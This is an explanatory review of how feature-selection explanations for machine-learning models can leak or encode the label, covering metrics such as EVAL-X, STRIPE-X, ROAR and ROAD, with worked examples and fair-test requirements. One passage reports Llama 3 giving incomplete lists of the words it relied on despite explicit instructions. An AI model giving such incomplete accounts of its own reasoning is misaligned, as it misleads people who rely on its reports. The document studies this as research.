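*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers both kinds of failure. An explanation consists of a choice of features and their values. It encodes if someone who already knew the values would learn more about the label from seeing that the method chose those features. Formally, v is the set of features shown, a is their values, and E_v is 1 if the method chooses v and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability, the label y is not independent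 of E_v given x_v = a.

In the three-feature example, knowing that feature 1 equals 1 leaves the two labels equally likely, but knowing that the selector chose to show feature 1 determines the label. Puli and colleagues give the example of a method that explains pneumonia diagnoses by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't.

They also show that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above an honest one. Their mathematical example fits the troponin case. Suppose troponin is abnormal in half of all patients, and each of the two images looks bad in half of them, independently of everything else. If troponin is abnormal, the heart scan correctly indicates whether the patient will die 90% of the time, and the X-ray is irrelevant. If troponin is normal, the X-ray is correct 90% of the time, and the heart scan is irrelevant. A predictor that sees a heart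 scan but not the troponin result should therefore give a 70% probability to the outcome the scan indicates, the average of 90% and 50%. The table gives the resulting scores in bits, where higher is better.

| What the explanation shows | Correct predictions | EVAL-X score | Encoding | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | 90% | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Only the relevant image | 90% | −0.64 | 0.15 | −3.57 |
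| Always the heart scan | 70% | −0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Always troponin | 50% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

If researchers only counted correct predictions, they couldn't tell that the second explanation leaves something out. The EVAL-X score, the average log probability assigned to the correct label, ranks it below the first explanation but above the last two, which don't encode.

STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

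STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[I(E_v; y | x_v = a)].

I is the mutual information between the choice and the label given the values, and it is zero if the method doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any honest one, a large enough α ranks the encoding one lower. They use α = 20, and the table uses the same value.

STRIPE-X is good at detecting encoding, but its overall ranking is questionable. A doctor might reasonably prefer seeing the relevant image for each patient, even without the troponin result, to seeing the heart scan every time. With α = 20, small errors in estimating the encoding also become large errors in the score.

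In experiments by Puli and colleagues, even REAL-X encoded information about the label in its choice of patch. Each image had four patches, two with a colour and two with a cat or dog, and the colour determined which animal gave the label. A complete explanation needs two patches, but the experiment allowed REAL-X to show only one. It always showed the relevant animal and never the colour. Training the predictor on random choices therefore stops rewarding the selector for an arbitrary code, but the selector can still leave out a feature like the colour when there is no room to show it.

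The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short reviews and list every word it had relied on. A typical review used one adjective for the day and another for the film, and sometimes added an instruction to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The reviews were artificial, but the omission matters because the model had been explicitly told to list all the words.

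### Making hidden features look real

Another way to prevent a code is to stop the predictor from knowing which features are hidden. Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues introduce, replaces hidden values with random draws from the values that each feature takes in the data. To make training easier, it replaces a proportion of each feature instead of removing some features completely. The predictor gets

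zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the real value of feature j, x̂ⱼ is the random draw, and mⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector sets.

On datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch in 100% of cases in a typical run, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. The INVASE figure is close to what would be expected under Ellinson and colleagues' theory, in which a jointly trained pair can leave the switch out in half of the cases and treat its absence as a sign of, say, warm weather. Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE.

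Independent draws can produce unlikely combinations, such as high iced tea sales on a snowy day, and a predictor might learn to spot them. But Hide&Seek still found the switch more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method that fills in the hidden features many times, based on the visible ones, and averages the predictions.

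Random replacement hides which features were selected, but the values can still leak information about the label. In the three-feature example, a selector could keep feature 1 only when it equals the label and replace it with a random draw otherwise. The value that reaches the predictor would then match the label 75% of the time, even though feature 1 is noise. EVAL-X would score this selector at only 50%. Training should favor showing feature 3 instead, because that gives better predictions, but it might not if the real evidence were spread over many features.

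A more thorough solution is to restrict the selector's input. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) mentions a method by Oosterhuis and colleagues in which the selector works in steps and has access only to the features it has already selected. In the chest pain example, it would have to select troponin before it could use the result to choose between the heart scan and the X-ray, so troponin would be part of the explanation.

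### Tests that delete the important features

Leakage can also distort tests of faithfulness. In a remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, researchers delete the features an explanation ranks highest in each case, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, they conclude that the explanation found the important features.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show how this test can penalise a good explanation. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test deletes it and trains a new model on the altered images. But the deletion leaves a hole, and the new model can learn to read the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score.

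Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

C is the correct class, M is the mask recording which pixels the test deleted, and x′ is the image after deletion. The left side determines how accurate the new model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the amount that cancels out if the mask is hard to infer from the image. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels hold 0 bits and the mask holds 1. Nothing cancels because the hole is clearly visible, so the new model can use the full bit.

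Their alternative, ROAD, fills the holes with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to infer. It also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD scores because ordinary deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the deleted area.

But ROAD doesn't completely solve the problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring an explanation's heat map usually improves its ROAD score, as it does with ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the model, so at least part of the score must depend on the shape of the highlighted area.

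Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can also give a bad explanation the best possible score. In the chest pain example, an explanation might show only the relevant image and leave out troponin. Once the test deletes that image, troponin and the irrelevant image don't help predict whether the patient will die. The explanation gets the top score because the new model can only guess.

### Written explanations that state the answer

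An explanation in words can give away the answer more directly. Suppose a model labels a film review positive and writes, "The reviewer loved it." A second model can predict the label from this sentence without seeing the review. It would do well at forward simulation (predicting the first model's output), but that wouldn't show that the sentence contains any information about how the first model reached its answer.

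*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a score that accounts for explanations that reveal the answer. A second model, the simulator, predicts the first model's output from the explanation alone. If the prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. Researchers then measure how much the explanations improve the simulator's predictions in the leaking and non-leaking groups, and take the unweighted average.

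Suppose 80% of explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 25 percentage points, while the other 20% raise it by 2 points. The ordinary average gain is 20.4 points, and the adjusted score is 13.5. The adjustment stops a method from getting a high score just by leaking more often. But most of the 13.5 points come from explanations that leak, so the separate results for the two groups are more informative than their average.

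The same work cautions that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. For example, "The reviewer calls the plot dull and the acting worse" gives away a negative label because it reports the evidence for that label.

### When choosing features for each case improves predictions

Instance-wise selection can also improve predictions for legitimate reasons. In a dataset with thousands of features and few patients, an ordinary network can fit chance patterns. Using only a few features for each patient limits this overfitting, much as the lasso does for a whole dataset.

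*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) tested two such models, LSPIN and a linear version called LLSPIN, on six datasets with few cases. On several, the models were much more accurate on test data than a standard network while using only a small share of the features. They also beat REAL-X and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, in most comparisons. To the researchers' surprise, LLSPIN did better than the more flexible LSPIN.

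The models choose features for test cases without access to the labels, so these gains can't come from seeing the answers. The comparison with a standard network is also fair, since both get the same inputs. The results are therefore good evidence that selecting features for each case can improve predictions.

These accuracy results are weaker evidence that the selected features explain the predictions. Test accuracy rules out leakage from the true label, but the part of the model that selects features could still encode the answer in its choice of features for the part that predicts. Beating REAL-X doesn't rule this out either, because REAL-X avoids such a code and loses some accuracy as a result. To show that the features are good evidence, researchers would have to check the selections with something like EVAL-X.

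*The Contextual Lasso* (2023) limits leakage through the design of the model. It divides the features into two groups. A neural network takes the contextual features z and produces coefficients for the explanatory features x, and the prediction is based on

x₁β₁(z) + x₂β₂(z) + … .

The method limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, averaged over the data, so many of them are zero in any given context.

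Suppose a high dose of a drug raises younger patients' chance of recovery and lowers older patients' chance by the same amount. If there are equal numbers of both, the effects cancel out, and an ordinary lasso would drop the dose from the model. The contextual lasso, with age as context, can give the dose a positive coefficient for younger patients and a negative one for older patients, which would improve predictions for new patients too.

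The network that chooses the coefficients has no access to the dose, so it can't encode the dose in them, but it can encode age. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network which produces a separate linear model for each case can encode the answer in the coefficients. If recovery depended only on age, the network could give blood pressure a positive coefficient for younger patients and a negative one for older patients. Because blood pressure is always positive, this could predict recovery well, but the coefficients would make it look as if blood pressure affected recovery. Users can guard against this by reading the contextual features as part of every explanation.

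### What a fair test requires

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by withholding explanations at test time, as student-teacher tests do. But a doctor or loan applicant has the explanation in front of them when they make a decision, so researchers often need to test it in use. A fair test then has several requirements:

- **The explanation method has no access to the true label of a test case.** Otherwise, it could produce a gain that nobody could repeat with a new patient.
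- **People in the control group get the model's output.** In the three-feature example, the misleading selector raises accuracy from 50% to 100% for someone who has learned its code and sees nothing else. It adds nothing for someone who already has the model's prediction. If the selection might also reveal how confident the model is, the control group needs the model's probability too.
- **Whoever uses the explanation hasn't learned a code.** For a model, this means training it on random selections. People can learn codes too, especially if researchers tell them the right answer after every case.
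- **Another control group sees which features the method selected, but not their values.** If these people improve as much as those who see the values, the gain comes from the choice of features and not from the evidence in them.
- **A further control group sees the same number of randomly chosen features.** Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, made this comparison with photographs of birds and trucks, using an unchanged classifier that couldn't have learned a code. With a fifth of each picture visible, the parts that L2X selected were no more useful to the classifier than random parts.
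- **The score uses probabilities as well as correct answers.** In the chest pain example, only the probabilities reveal that the explanation left out troponin.

In the control that hides the values, a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the method selects features just to signal the answer. When the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, any explanation that highlights the object gives away the answer through the object's position. People would do just as well if the highlighted pixels were blank, yet the explanation would be correct. Such a gain is still a reason to look at what the method selected.
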